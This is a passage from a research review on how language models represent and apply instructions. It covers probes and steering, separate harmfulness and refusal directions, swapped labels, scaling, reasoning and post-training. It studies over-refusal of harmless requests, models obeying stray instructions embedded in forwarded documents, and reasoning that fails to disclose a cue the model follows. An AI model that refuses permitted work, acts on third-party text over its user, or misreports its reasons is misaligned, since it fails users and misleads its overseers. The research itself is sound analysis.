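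Steering provided a more direct test on four of the conflicts. Without steering, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its replies. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe for each conflict, averaged the four directions and added the average at layer 12, which raised the figure to 53.0%. But the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%, so an accurate probe can find a direction that has almost no effect on the reply.

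The steered replies weren't always what an operator would want. When told to write in the present tense, Llama switched from the past to the future, and the marking program accepted this because it found no past-tense verbs. Llama's reply to a user who had asked how to save money was that he wouldn't be able to. The researchers excluded replies that had broken down into repetition. This matters because one setting appeared to reach 27.6% even though 98.3% of its output was repetition loops.

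### When readable information doesn't control behaviour

A probe is a separate program that researchers train to find a property in a model's activations, and it will use any trace of that property. The model's later layers may ignore the trace or respond to something else that usually accompanies it. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can strengthen it by steering, remove it, or swap in activations from another run. Changing other parts of the activations by a similar amount should have less effect, since a large enough disturbance to any part of a model will change its output.

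*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving around a simple grid, where a probe could recover their estimate of the grid's state from their activations. After the agents reasoned in writing, their actions fitted that estimate better, even though the recovered estimate had become less precise. Changing the written reasoning, sometimes by inserting a single suggested action, strongly changed which action the agent preferred.

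Robot-control models often repeat a habitual action whatever the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that a probe could still identify the object a robot had been told to handle, even though the instruction contributed little to the robot's actions. One measure of this contribution is based on attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. By that measure, the instruction's share for one model was 26% to 28% in one simulated test set, 9.7% with a real robot and about 1.7% in another simulation. A small share can still determine what the robot does, so this measure doesn't establish whether the model used the instruction.

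Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, ran causal tests on similar failures and reached a different conclusion. Suppose a robot can see objects A and B and always picks up B out of habit. Ji and colleagues treat the activations for each object as a sum of its appearance, v, a habit signal, P, which is attached to B, and an instruction signal, I, which is attached to whichever object the instruction names. Subtracting B's activations from A's under each instruction gives

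told to pick A: D₁ = v_A − v_B − P + I

told to pick B: D₂ = v_A − v_B − P − I

so I = (D₁ − D₂) ÷ 2

Everything that doesn't depend on the instruction cancels out. The researchers added a multiple of I to the activations for the named object, without retraining the model, and its success rate rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. Shifting the habit signal towards the named object gave a success rate of 50.8%. On their account, the model responds to the instruction, but the habit is stronger.

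The multiple was 32, however, so the result shows that later layers can respond to the signal when it is greatly amplified, but not that they respond to it at its normal strength. Ji and colleagues also gave the model an extra training objective that rewarded it for making the named object easy to read from its activations. Success on a broader set of tasks rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. The instruction signal became about four times as large but kept nearly the same direction, so the training seems mostly to have strengthened an existing signal. The training also adjusted the rest of the model, which may account for some of the improvement.

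Researchers could also run a causal test on a rule's purpose. Suppose two shops' system prompts contain the same ban on discussing competitors' products, but earlier details suggest different reasons for it: falling sales in one and a recent lawsuit over false claims in the other. Researchers would copy the activations of the ban's last token from the lawsuit prompt into a run with the sales prompt, using several layers at once because of what Bigoulaeva and colleagues found. If those activations carry the purpose and the model uses it, the model should become more willing to tell a customer where to find a cheaper kettle. Copying from a third prompt that rewords the ban but keeps the worry about sales should change little. A probe alone wouldn't be enough, because it might detect only that the prompt mentioned a lawsuit.

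## How models represent whether a rule applies

A pharmacy might give its website assistant the rule "If the request asks for medical advice, refuse; otherwise answer." To follow it, the model has to decide whether the condition holds and then choose the matching action. If the model refuses to give the pharmacy's opening hours, the reply doesn't show which step went wrong. The model may have mistaken the question for a request for medical advice, or it may have judged the question correctly and refused anyway.

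### Finding the two steps

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked for these steps inside three open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B). They mention the medical-advice rule as typical of real prompts but tested a simpler rule of the same form: "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat." Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model completed it with one word. They also translated the rule and examples into Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, keeping the numerals and the two answer words unchanged. Every model answered at least 92.6% of the items correctly in every language.

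They then used activation patching at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. Copying activations from a prompt with a low number into one with a high number can change "dog" to "cat", but it doesn't show which step the layer is involved in, because the low number changes both whether the condition is met and the answer word. So Thavarasa and Sukumar added prompts with a swapped rule, in which high numbers give "cat" and low numbers give "dog". In the table, the run that receives the activations has the standard rule and a high number, so its answer without patching is "dog".

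| Prompt that supplies the activations | Condition met? | That prompt's own answer | Expected answer if the layer holds the verdict | Expected answer if the layer holds the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, low number | No | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, high number | Yes | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, low number | No | dog | cat | dog |

The last row is the most informative. Both prompts normally lead to "dog", but if the copied activations encode the verdict "condition not met", the receiving run should apply its own rule to that verdict and answer "cat". In the smaller Gemma model with English prompts, this happened at least 97% of the time at layers 20 to 22, while copying from the swapped rule with a high number never changed the answer. At layer 23, the first kind of copying produced "cat" 0% of the time, and the second changed the answer 99% of the time. So the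 last token's activations encode the verdict first and the answer word in the next layer.

The model seems to compute earlier, at the number's token, whether the rule applies. Patching that token had the most effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20.

Thavarasa and Sukumar also measured how far a patch moves the model towards the other answer:

R = (LD_patched − LD_base) ÷ (LD_supplier − LD_base)

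LD is the model's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat". R is 0 if the patch leaves the scores unchanged and 1 if it moves them to those of the prompt that supplied the patch. Patching along a single learned "truth" direction gave an R of 0.67, compared with 0.03 for a random direction of the same size.

The researchers tested three models in six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations met a criterion set in advance. At the chosen layer, the swapped rule with a low number had to change the answer at least 60% of the time, and the swapped rule with a high number could change it no more than 20% of the time. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, reached 57% at that layer and met the criterion at a nearby one.

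### How far each step carries over

For the action step, the researchers trained a small set of directions at the layer where the answer word takes over. Exchanging activations along these directions switched "dog" and "cat" correctly on all 32 test items in each model, but switched "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In the smaller Gemma model, the directions learned from English prompts still switched "dog" and "cat" at least 97% of the time when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese. The directions therefore depend on the particular output words and not on the language of the rule. A developer who found such directions for "refuse" couldn't assume that they would also work for "decline".

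Training on two word pairs at once, "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow", didn't produce a general switch either. The result switched "fox" and "owl" less than 1% of the time. For "flag" and "approve", which are closer in meaning to a trained pair, success ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on how many directions the researchers used.

The judgment step, by contrast, appeared at a similar depth in all six languages. It also appeared for five conditions: thresholds of 3, 5 and 7, membership in a short list of numbers, and whether a letter is a vowel.

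This comparison is somewhat uneven because the action step faced a stricter test, which required it to transfer. For the judgment step, Thavarasa and Sukumar mostly repeated the search in each new setting rather than learning a truth direction from one kind of condition and trying it on another. For the extra kinds of condition, they also relied on the patch in the table's first row, which changes the verdict and the word together. That patch worked at least 97% of the time from layer 21, two layers before the word took over in the main test, so a shared judgment step is plausible but less well tested.

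Another possibility is that the activations carry the number rather than the result of the comparison. One way to test this would be to copy activations from a prompt that asks whether 4 is greater than 3 into one that asks whether 2 is greater than 5. The model would answer "dog" if the activations carry the result, because 4 is greater than 3, and "cat" if they carry the number, because 4 isn't greater than 5. Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that they didn't run this test.

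A model could also work out the threshold from the eight worked examples without using the rule's text. Similarly, the models that Webson and Pavlick trained on a few examples learned even when the instructions were irrelevant. The experiment may therefore show how models apply a pattern, whether they got it from the rule or from the examples.

The conditions were also unusually clear, such as whether 7 is greater than 5. A rule about medical advice is harder to apply, because a customer who asks whether to take a tablet with food may or may not be asking for medical advice. The models chose between fixed answers, some of them two tokens long, and never wrote a free reply. The pattern still held in the smaller Gemma model when the answers were "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve", so it doesn't depend on the answers being animals.

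Within these limits, the result is evidence against the simplest kind of template matching, in which a familiar prompt directly triggers an answer word. It doesn't help distinguish literal reading from intent inference, because both require determining whether the condition holds.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Safety training teaches models to refuse a request if it is harmful, which is a rule of the same form with a much vaguer condition. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2) represent harmfulness, the condition, separately from refusal, the action.

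They started from the fixed markers that software places between the user's message and the model's reply. Without these markers, the models refused fewer harmful requests. For Llama 3, the rate fell from 96% to 58.9%. This suggested that a model might register harm by the end of the user's message but settle on refusing only at the markers. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the message and at the last marker, using the score

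s(h) = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for answered harmless requests)

A positive score means a new request lies closer to the refused harmful ones. The useful cases are the model's mistakes, when it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the message, these mistakes mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last marker they grouped by whether the model refused.

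Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions have different effects. They then asked after each request whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different answers. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model reply negatively without changing its judgment of the request.

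This could explain some over-refusal. Llama 3 refused the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about a trading strategy called a strangle. The activations could represent the question as harmless by its last word, and something else, such as a learned association with "strangle", could still make the model more likely to refuse.

### How often refused requests look harmless inside

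Zhao and colleagues checked this on harmless XSTest prompts that each model had refused. They averaged the score over all layers at the last token of the message. The averaged score classed 100% of these prompts as harmless for Llama 2, 91.6% for Qwen2 and 78.5% for Llama 3. So for roughly a fifth of Llama 3's mistaken refusals, the activations also leaned towards harmful, and the first step may have gone wrong.

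These percentages may be too high. The harmless requests used for comparison could include other XSTest questions that the model had answered, while the harmful requests came from different collections. A refused XSTest question might lie closer to the harmless group because it shares XSTest's style.

Probes trained to detect harmful requests may partly be detecting how the requests are phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on model activations to detect harmful requests, then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the altered requests as harmless, but 83% to 100% when GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. *The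 Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) also reports that probes for types of harm respond to harmless words such as "say" and "top".

A classifier that relies on phrasing shows that harmful and harmless test sets can differ in ways unrelated to harm, and a direction computed from such sets may pick up those differences. It doesn't show that the model itself relies on phrasing. Wang and colleagues' work also differs from the 2025 experiment on harmfulness and refusal, because they mostly used the last layer and didn't steer the models.

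Later work mostly supports the separation. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate directions in five model families, but the separation depended on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports nearly perpendicular directions for harmfulness and refusal in gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers about the requests. It also appeared to change 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but this effect disappeared when compared with steering along a random direction of equal size. The causal evidence is therefore less general than the geometric evidence. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) states, with suitable caution, that recognising harm and refusing "appear to be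 separable processes".

Reblitz-Richardson also tested how much of its moral judgment a model uses when it refuses requests. In OLMo-3-7B, copying activations along more moral directions kept increasing the effect on the model's judgments of right and wrong, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off. Refusal seemed to depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm. This finding is based on 42 pairs of requests, and the uncertainty range for one measure of the gap between judgment and refusal included zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal depended on the moral directions about as much as judgment did, so the OLMo finding doesn't hold for all language models.

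Over-refusal may work differently from correct refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making a dangerous gas. The activations for refused tasks lay among those for answered tasks of the same kind. The average direction from answered to refused tasks only partly matched the general refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.41. Removing the general direction cut correct refusals from 65% to 20% and mistaken ones from 55% to 25%. Steering tailored to each task eliminated mistaken refusals and left correct ones at 30%. The main data contained only 48 mistaken refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, so the claim that each task has its own over-refusal direction needs a larger test.

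A model, at least a small open one, can probably represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. It is much less certain how often this explains real over-refusals. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the remedy depends on the cause, because a model that misjudged the request may need better training data, while one that judged it correctly needs a repair to the later step that turns the judgment into a response. The paper withdraws its own attempt to distinguish the two cases with a probe.

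### A proposed test for purpose

These studies concern whether a rule's condition holds, not why anyone wrote the rule. The dog-and-cat rule has no purpose. For the rule to refuse harmful requests, the condition and the purpose are nearly the same, because the purpose is to prevent harm. They differ more clearly in operators' rules. For example, a model could judge perfectly whether a request concerns a competitor's product without representing the shop owner's wish to keep customers.

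What follows is a proposal for testing this, not a report of an experiment. It develops the earlier test with two shops that share a ban, one because of falling sales and the other because of a lawsuit. The details that reveal the reason must come before the ban, because a token's activations can draw only on earlier text. The two owners would want opposite replies to these questions:

| Reason for the ban | "Where else could I buy this kettle more cheaply?" | "My rival-brand charger keeps cutting out. Is that a known fault?" |
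|---|---|---|
| Falling sales | Decline | Answer |
| Lawsuit over false claims | Answer | Decline |

Researchers would first check that the model's replies follow this pattern without any intervention. If they don't, there is no effect of purpose to locate. They would then write many versions of each shop's background, keep the ban identical, and compute a purpose direction:

p = (average h at the end of the ban, sales versions) − (average h at the end of the ban, lawsuit versions)

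Next they would add p to the activations in new lawsuit prompts and ask both questions. If p carries the purpose and the model uses it, the model should start declining the kettle question and start answering the one about the charger. One number captures both changes:

purpose effect = rise in the share of kettle questions declined − rise in the share of charger questions declined

A complete switch would score 100 − (−100) = 200 percentage points. An intervention that only made the model more cautious would raise both shares, and the score would stay near zero. If the kettle question were asked alone, a general change in the model's willingness to answer would look like a change of purpose.

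To check that the direction p represents more than talk of lawsuits, researchers could use a background in which a customer sued the shop over a slippery floor. That lawsuit gives no reason for the ban, so it shouldn't have the same effect. They should also try p on a different rule that could serve either purpose, such as a ban on quoting other shops' prices. If p worked only for the original ban, it would resemble the directions that switched "dog" and "cat" but not "fox" and "owl".

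A negative result would be hard to interpret because the model might work out the ban's purpose only when it reaches the customer's question, in which case researchers would have to look at later tokens. A positive result could come from a heuristic, since the model may have learned from its training text that companies in legal trouble avoid making claims about products. Repeating the test with a reason that few companies have ever had for such a ban would make that explanation less likely.

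## Model size and reasoning effort

Researchers have mostly studied the activations of small models, but operators often deploy much larger ones and can pay for them to reason at length before answering. If models match wording because they are small or reason too little, greater size and more reasoning should both reduce the problem. Some results fit this prediction. When Dong and colleagues varied the prompts in IFEval, GPT-5 lost less than a fifth of its score and Qwen3-0.6B lost more than half. But the two models also differ in their training data, their post-training and nearly everything else, so this comparison doesn't show that size caused the gap.

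### Examples with the labels swapped

Suppose a prompt contains 32 film reviews, with every favourable one labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one labelled "positive", followed by a new review for the model to label. If the new review is favourable, a model that follows the examples will label it "negative", while one that relies on the usual meaning of the words will label it "positive".

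In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the prompt's examples on six classification tasks. They scored answers against the original labels, so a score well below 50% meant the model had followed the swap. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with the original labels and 22.5% when every label was swapped. Small models' scores hardly changed, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

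This was good evidence that large models could let a prompt outweigh a word's familiar associations. It is weaker evidence about instructions, because the prompts contained only inputs and labels, with no explanation of why anyone would want praise labelled "negative". A person who received 32 mislabelled reviews might well suspect a mistake and label the next one correctly, so following the swap isn't necessarily the better guess at what the user wants.

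A later paper on small models, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), found that 51.6% and 52.6% of the models' answers on two sets of reviews matched the swapped labels, close to the 50% expected by chance. It also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero under the paper's definition, which counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the swapped one. No answer can match both when there are only two labels.

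Evidence from a public contest in the same period seems to conflict with the swapped-label result. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected tasks on which larger models do worse. "Larger" here means trained with more compute, through either more parameters or more data. In one of the 11 tasks that won prizes, out of 99 entries, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a deliberate spelling mistake, and larger models corrected the mistake more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what text normally looks like and less on the prompt.

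The number of examples may explain part of the conflict, since Wei and colleagues gave 16 for each label. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that a single worked example made the trend flat or U-shaped on all the prize tasks. Even without an example, performance on six of the eleven tasks recovered in even larger models. On one prize task, performance improved with scale and then got worse. The prompt for that task instructed the model to ignore any further instructions in the text that followed, and that text included one.

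### Stray instructions inside a document

A user forwards an email about a server failure and asks a model to extract the names, places, times and events. The email also includes notes between colleagues. One colleague asks for lines of no more than 15 characters, to suit a mobile display. Another says any Python scripts must follow a certain style guide, and a manager wants the key points of the weekly report in a numbered list. The user didn't write any of these notes, and none of them concerns the user's request.

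The example comes from DistractionIF, a test that Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Curse of Helpfulness*. Each item has one main task, such as translating a text or turning it into a table, and a document with three stray instructions drawn from a pool of about 40. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the items, a correct answer for each, and five yes-or-no criteria. One criterion checks the main task, three check that the model ignored each stray instruction, and one checks the format. A response passes only if it meets all five. GPT-4o marked the responses, and the researchers audited 200 of its judgments for each of several models.

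The items come in three layouts. In the first, the user sends the task and the document together. In the second, the user sends the document first and the task in a later message. In the third, the task is in the system prompt and the user sends the document, as might happen in an operator's tool for processing customers' emails.

Su and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3.2, Kimi K2, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. With reasoning turned off, the smallest Qwen3 model passed an average of 66.0% of the items across the layouts, the 8-billion-parameter model passed 59.1%, and the largest passed 37.6%. Most of the drop occurred above 8 billion parameters.

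The paper describes an inverse trend with model size across "a broad range of models", but only the Qwen3 models cover a series of sizes. The leading commercial models generally scored higher than the rest, though none was fully reliable. Those models are presumably large, so size alone doesn't make a model follow stray instructions.

The smallest model's score may also overstate its judgment. Three of the five criteria reward ignoring something, and a model that doesn't recognise the manager's remark as a request will ignore it without judging whose request it was. The marking may also be unfair to larger models, because a numbered list is an ordinary way to present extracted details, and a model that uses one by default would seem to have obeyed the manager. Running the same tasks without the notes would show how often this happens.

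### Whose purpose counts

The notes in DistractionIF are casual remarks with varied wording, so a model has to interpret them. For example, it has to infer that a manager who wants something to "look neat" on a slide is asking for a certain format. Larger models are generally better at this, and post-training rewards them for acting on requests. A larger model may therefore find more requests in the same document without getting correspondingly better at judging which ones to act on.

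If so, the model can be right about what the manager wanted and still fail, because only the user's purpose counts here. Simple word matching is a poor explanation for why larger models do worse, since small models can match words too. A learned heuristic, such as doing whatever any text in the prompt asks, remains possible. One could ask the model whom the manager was addressing, much as Fan and colleagues asked models directly whether a rule applied. If the model answers "the staff" after numbering its own list to suit the manager, it can identify whom the request was meant for but didn't use that when responding.

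Su and colleagues offer an explanation based on probabilities. They measured how expected a given answer is to a model, using

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

margin ratio = perplexity of a distracted answer ÷ perplexity of a correct answer

A model has lower perplexity on text it predicts better, so a high ratio means that it predicts the correct answer much better than the distracted one. The ratio was 2.24 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.30 for the 32-billion one. Su and colleagues conclude that scaling weakens the distinction between correct and distracted behaviour. However, the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model and the correct ones from Gemini 3 Pro. Larger Qwen3 models may predict the distracted answers better simply because their writing is more like the largest model's. Distracted answers from another company's model would make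 a fairer comparison.

Their remedy is reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B wrote a group of answers for each of 2,000 training items, and the training favoured answers that met more of the five criteria than the rest of the group. Every training item had the task and the document in one message.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task and document in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
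| Document first, task in a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Task in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| IFEval | 82.1% | 83.0% |

The largest gain was in a layout that the training didn't include, so the model learned more than where in a message to look for the task. The margin ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, which seems too small to explain the improvement. Because the same procedure produced the training and test items, the model could also have learned to ignore anything in a document that sounds like an instruction. A model that did this would fail when a user forwards an email and writes "Please do what she asks."

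### What else changes with size

After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 69.3% on DistractionIF, slightly above the 0.6-billion-parameter model without it. Training can therefore offset whatever disadvantage comes with larger size.

Differences in training and architecture, as well as size, may have helped to produce the original trend. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all the models in the series learned from the same large collection of text, so differences in that text don't explain the trend. But Alibaba put its flagship models through four stages of post-training and trained the smaller ones mainly by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one. The models up to 32 billion parameters that Su and colleagues used for their probability analysis are dense, meaning that the whole network processes every token. The 235-billion-parameter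 model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token.

Wei and colleagues had a cleaner comparison in Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and share the same training data and procedure, so size is the only planned difference. Larger PaLM models followed swapped labels more, with scores as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. When every label was swapped, the tuned models' scores fell no lower than about the level of guessing at any of the three sizes. Instruction tuning had mostly removed the ability to follow swapped labels that came with greater size. A different kind of tuning, described in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), restored this ability at every size tested.

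Meta released each size of Llama 2 both with and without chat training, so the two can be compared. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (2024) asked models to translate text that itself contained an instruction. Without a worked example, larger untuned models tended to do worse. The chat models either improved with size or got worse and then recovered. Post-training therefore does not always produce the downward trend seen in the post-trained Qwen3 models.

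### Step-by-step reasoning

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers usually give the reasoning model extra training as well. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoided this problem by testing the same models with and without a request to reason step by step. On IFEval's simple constraints, reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of the 14 models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

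The researchers then read more than 1,500 examples from IFEval and a harder test. Reasoning helped models produce valid JSON or use the letter "q" six times. It hurt when a model focused on planning the content and exceeded a word limit, or added a helpful English explanation to a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

Li and colleagues suspected that reasoning draws attention away from the constraint. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces the next one. They measured

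constraint attention = average attention weight on the tokens that state the constraint

attention drop = constraint attention without reasoning − constraint attention with reasoning

They averaged both terms over the tokens of the final answer. The drop was usually positive, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it was larger where reasoning had made the answer fail. The positive drop alone is weak evidence, because attention weights add up to one across all the earlier text, so several paragraphs of reasoning will tend to reduce the share left for everything before them. The difference between successes and failures is more informative, though it doesn't show that low attention caused the failures. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found the opposite in maths problems with added constraints, where failed answers had *higher* attention to the constraint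 across seven models. Both results can hold if the maths failures were mostly wrong solutions rather than broken constraints, but then more attention to a constraint isn't always better.

Models often scored higher after reviewing their answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked its own reasoning and reply, its score with reasoning rose from 79.5% to 87.6%, slightly above its 86.5% without reasoning. This suggests that the model could represent the constraints well enough but had trouble following them. Some of the smallest models scored lower after reviewing their answers.

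Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, used a tighter control. Qwen3 has a built-in reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, so he could keep both the model and the wording of the task the same. Across five sizes, reasoning lowered IFEval scores by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. (Some of those switches may be near-ties.) The effect depended on the kind of constraint:

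| Kind of constraint | Effect of reasoning, all answers | Effect where answer lengths were within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, such as counting or organising the whole reply | +5.3 points | +3.6 points |
| Precision, where one stray word or mark breaks the rule | −8.5 points | −1.8 points |
| Other | +0.6 points | +0.5 points |

Much of the loss on precision was therefore associated with changes in answer length. Senthil Kumar chose the groups after seeing Qwen3's results, which would make the split unconvincing on its own. But he then applied the same groups to four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, and all four improved on planning and got worse on precision. In the planning group, the relevance of the written reasoning to the constraint hardly predicted whether the answer met it.

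IFEval's constraints are explicit, so these experiments reveal little about whether reasoning helps a model infer a purpose. DistractionIF tests this more directly, but its results are mixed. Reasoning lowered the scores of the dense Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but raised those of all three mixture-of-experts models. One of the three has only 30 billion parameters in total, so the benefit can't depend on size alone. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of architecture and scale.

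More recent evidence doesn't show a uniform benefit either. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) tested 13 models on business instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,094 violations with reasoning and 1,202 without, a reduction of 9%. GPT-5 had the fewest violations, 660, but it differs from the other models in much more than reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested six open models with adjustable effort, including versions of DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2, on prompts with cues favouring a particular answer. Raising the effort barely changed how often any of the six models followed the cue, although GLM 5.2 wrote about as much reasoning at either setting. For gpt-oss-120b, effort mainly changed how often the written reasoning disclosed that the model was following a cue. When the model followed an explicit cue from the user, the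 disclosure rate was 15% at low effort and 82% at high effort.

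## What post-training teaches about instructions

Post-training can change how models treat instructions. It made the PaLM models worse at following swapped labels and a Qwen3 model better at ignoring stray instructions. It might teach models to infer an instruction's purpose, or it might mainly teach them what a good reply looks like and how to meet the most common kinds of constraint.

### Instructions with the content removed

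By 2023, instruction-tuned models could do tasks absent from their training, and many people assumed they had learned to follow instructions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this by removing content from the training instructions. Each of their more than 800 tasks had a written definition and worked examples. Their "simplified" definitions listed only the permitted labels for classification tasks and were blank for most other tasks. Their "delusive" examples had the right format but wrong answers.

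A T5 model with 770 million parameters did almost as well on new tasks with simplified task definitions as with full ones. Misleading examples in the training data did little harm with 50 or fewer training items per task. With 200 items per task, correct examples began to help slightly.

After training on one item per task, the model gave a permitted label 97% of the time, up from 27%, and its classification accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scores 42.6%, so the model could have made nearly all of this gain just by learning the output format. With 200 items per task, its accuracy reached 52%, which random guessing doesn't explain.

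Each experiment removed one source of information but left another. The model with simplified definitions still had two worked examples in its prompt, and a reader can often guess the task from those. The model trained on delusive examples still had the definitions and received correct examples when tested.

Kung and Peng's later results also complicate the claim that models make little use of definitions. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 varied instructions, lost 9.6 points on tasks that require written answers when Kung and Peng simplified the definitions. When they trained Alpaca further on the same collection of tasks, the version with simplified definitions scored only 3 points below the version with full ones. A model can therefore use full definitions and still learn to perform nearly as well with simplified ones. Kung and Peng acknowledge that models may have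 some understanding of instructions before any tuning, a possibility they didn't study.

### Training on responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, studied that possibility by removing the instructions altogether. They started with base models, which have had no post-training. Given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model may simply continue with a request for a cake recipe. Normal instruction tuning and their alternative, response tuning, minimise different averages:

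instruction tuning: average of −log p(response | instruction)

response tuning: average of −log p(response | empty text)

Response tuning trains a model on 1,030 good answers without the questions. A judge model then compared the model's replies to new instructions with those of a normally tuned model. Response-tuned Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the base model won 2.4%. The results were almost the same for OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining.

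Narrower training worked too, though less well. Llama 2 trained only to write poems from their titles won 22.9% of comparisons, and it gave ordinary answers to requests unlike the poetry ones. Training on chess games didn't help. Hewitt and colleagues even got 24.4% without training the model, by adjusting its output with three handwritten rules that don't refer to the instruction. The rules made the reply more likely to end as it got longer, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts.

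This is strong evidence that a model can learn the basic habit of answering from a superficial change in output format. But a response-tuned model can't have matched a request to instructions in its tuning data, because that data contained none. It must have learned how responses relate to instructions during pretraining. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, which independently proposed response tuning in the same year, suggests that models may learn this partly from question-and-answer websites. If so, the model could still be matching requests to templates it learned in pretraining.

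Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether base models assign a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to a response to another instruction. Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after. A model can pass this test without interpreting the instruction much, because the other response was chosen at random and would usually be about a different subject. A harder test would compare two tiramisu recipes, only one of which keeps to a requested length.

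Later work partly supports the view that tuning brings out existing abilities. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) studied seven pairs of base and tuned models and found an internal direction for using analogies in every base model. Tuning mostly changed how much that direction affected the output. However, *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that tuning changes how attention links words to an instruction, and reports that tuning also changes how models process repeated information. So tuning can change internal processing as well as the form of the reply.

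### Meanings that the words don't state

Neither of those experiments required a model to recover an unstated meaning. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested this with implicatures, which are meanings that a speaker conveys without stating them. Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers "I have to work". For most models, the researchers counted an answer as correct if

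p(exchange + "which means no") > p(exchange + "which means yes")

The study used 600 such exchanges. People averaged 86.2%, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows models trained in different ways, including a matched pair from the company Cohere.

| Model | Post-training | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| BlenderBot 2.7B | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
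| Flan-T5 11B | One instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4 | Varied instructions | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Cohere base 52B | None | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Cohere command 52B | Varied instructions | 60.2% | 75.4% |

GPT-4 scored 86.5% on Ruis and colleagues' test of implied meaning when the prompt's examples showed step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that tuning with a different instruction for each training example matters for understanding implied meaning, but concede that they ran no controlled test of this and that companies had kept much of the training secret.

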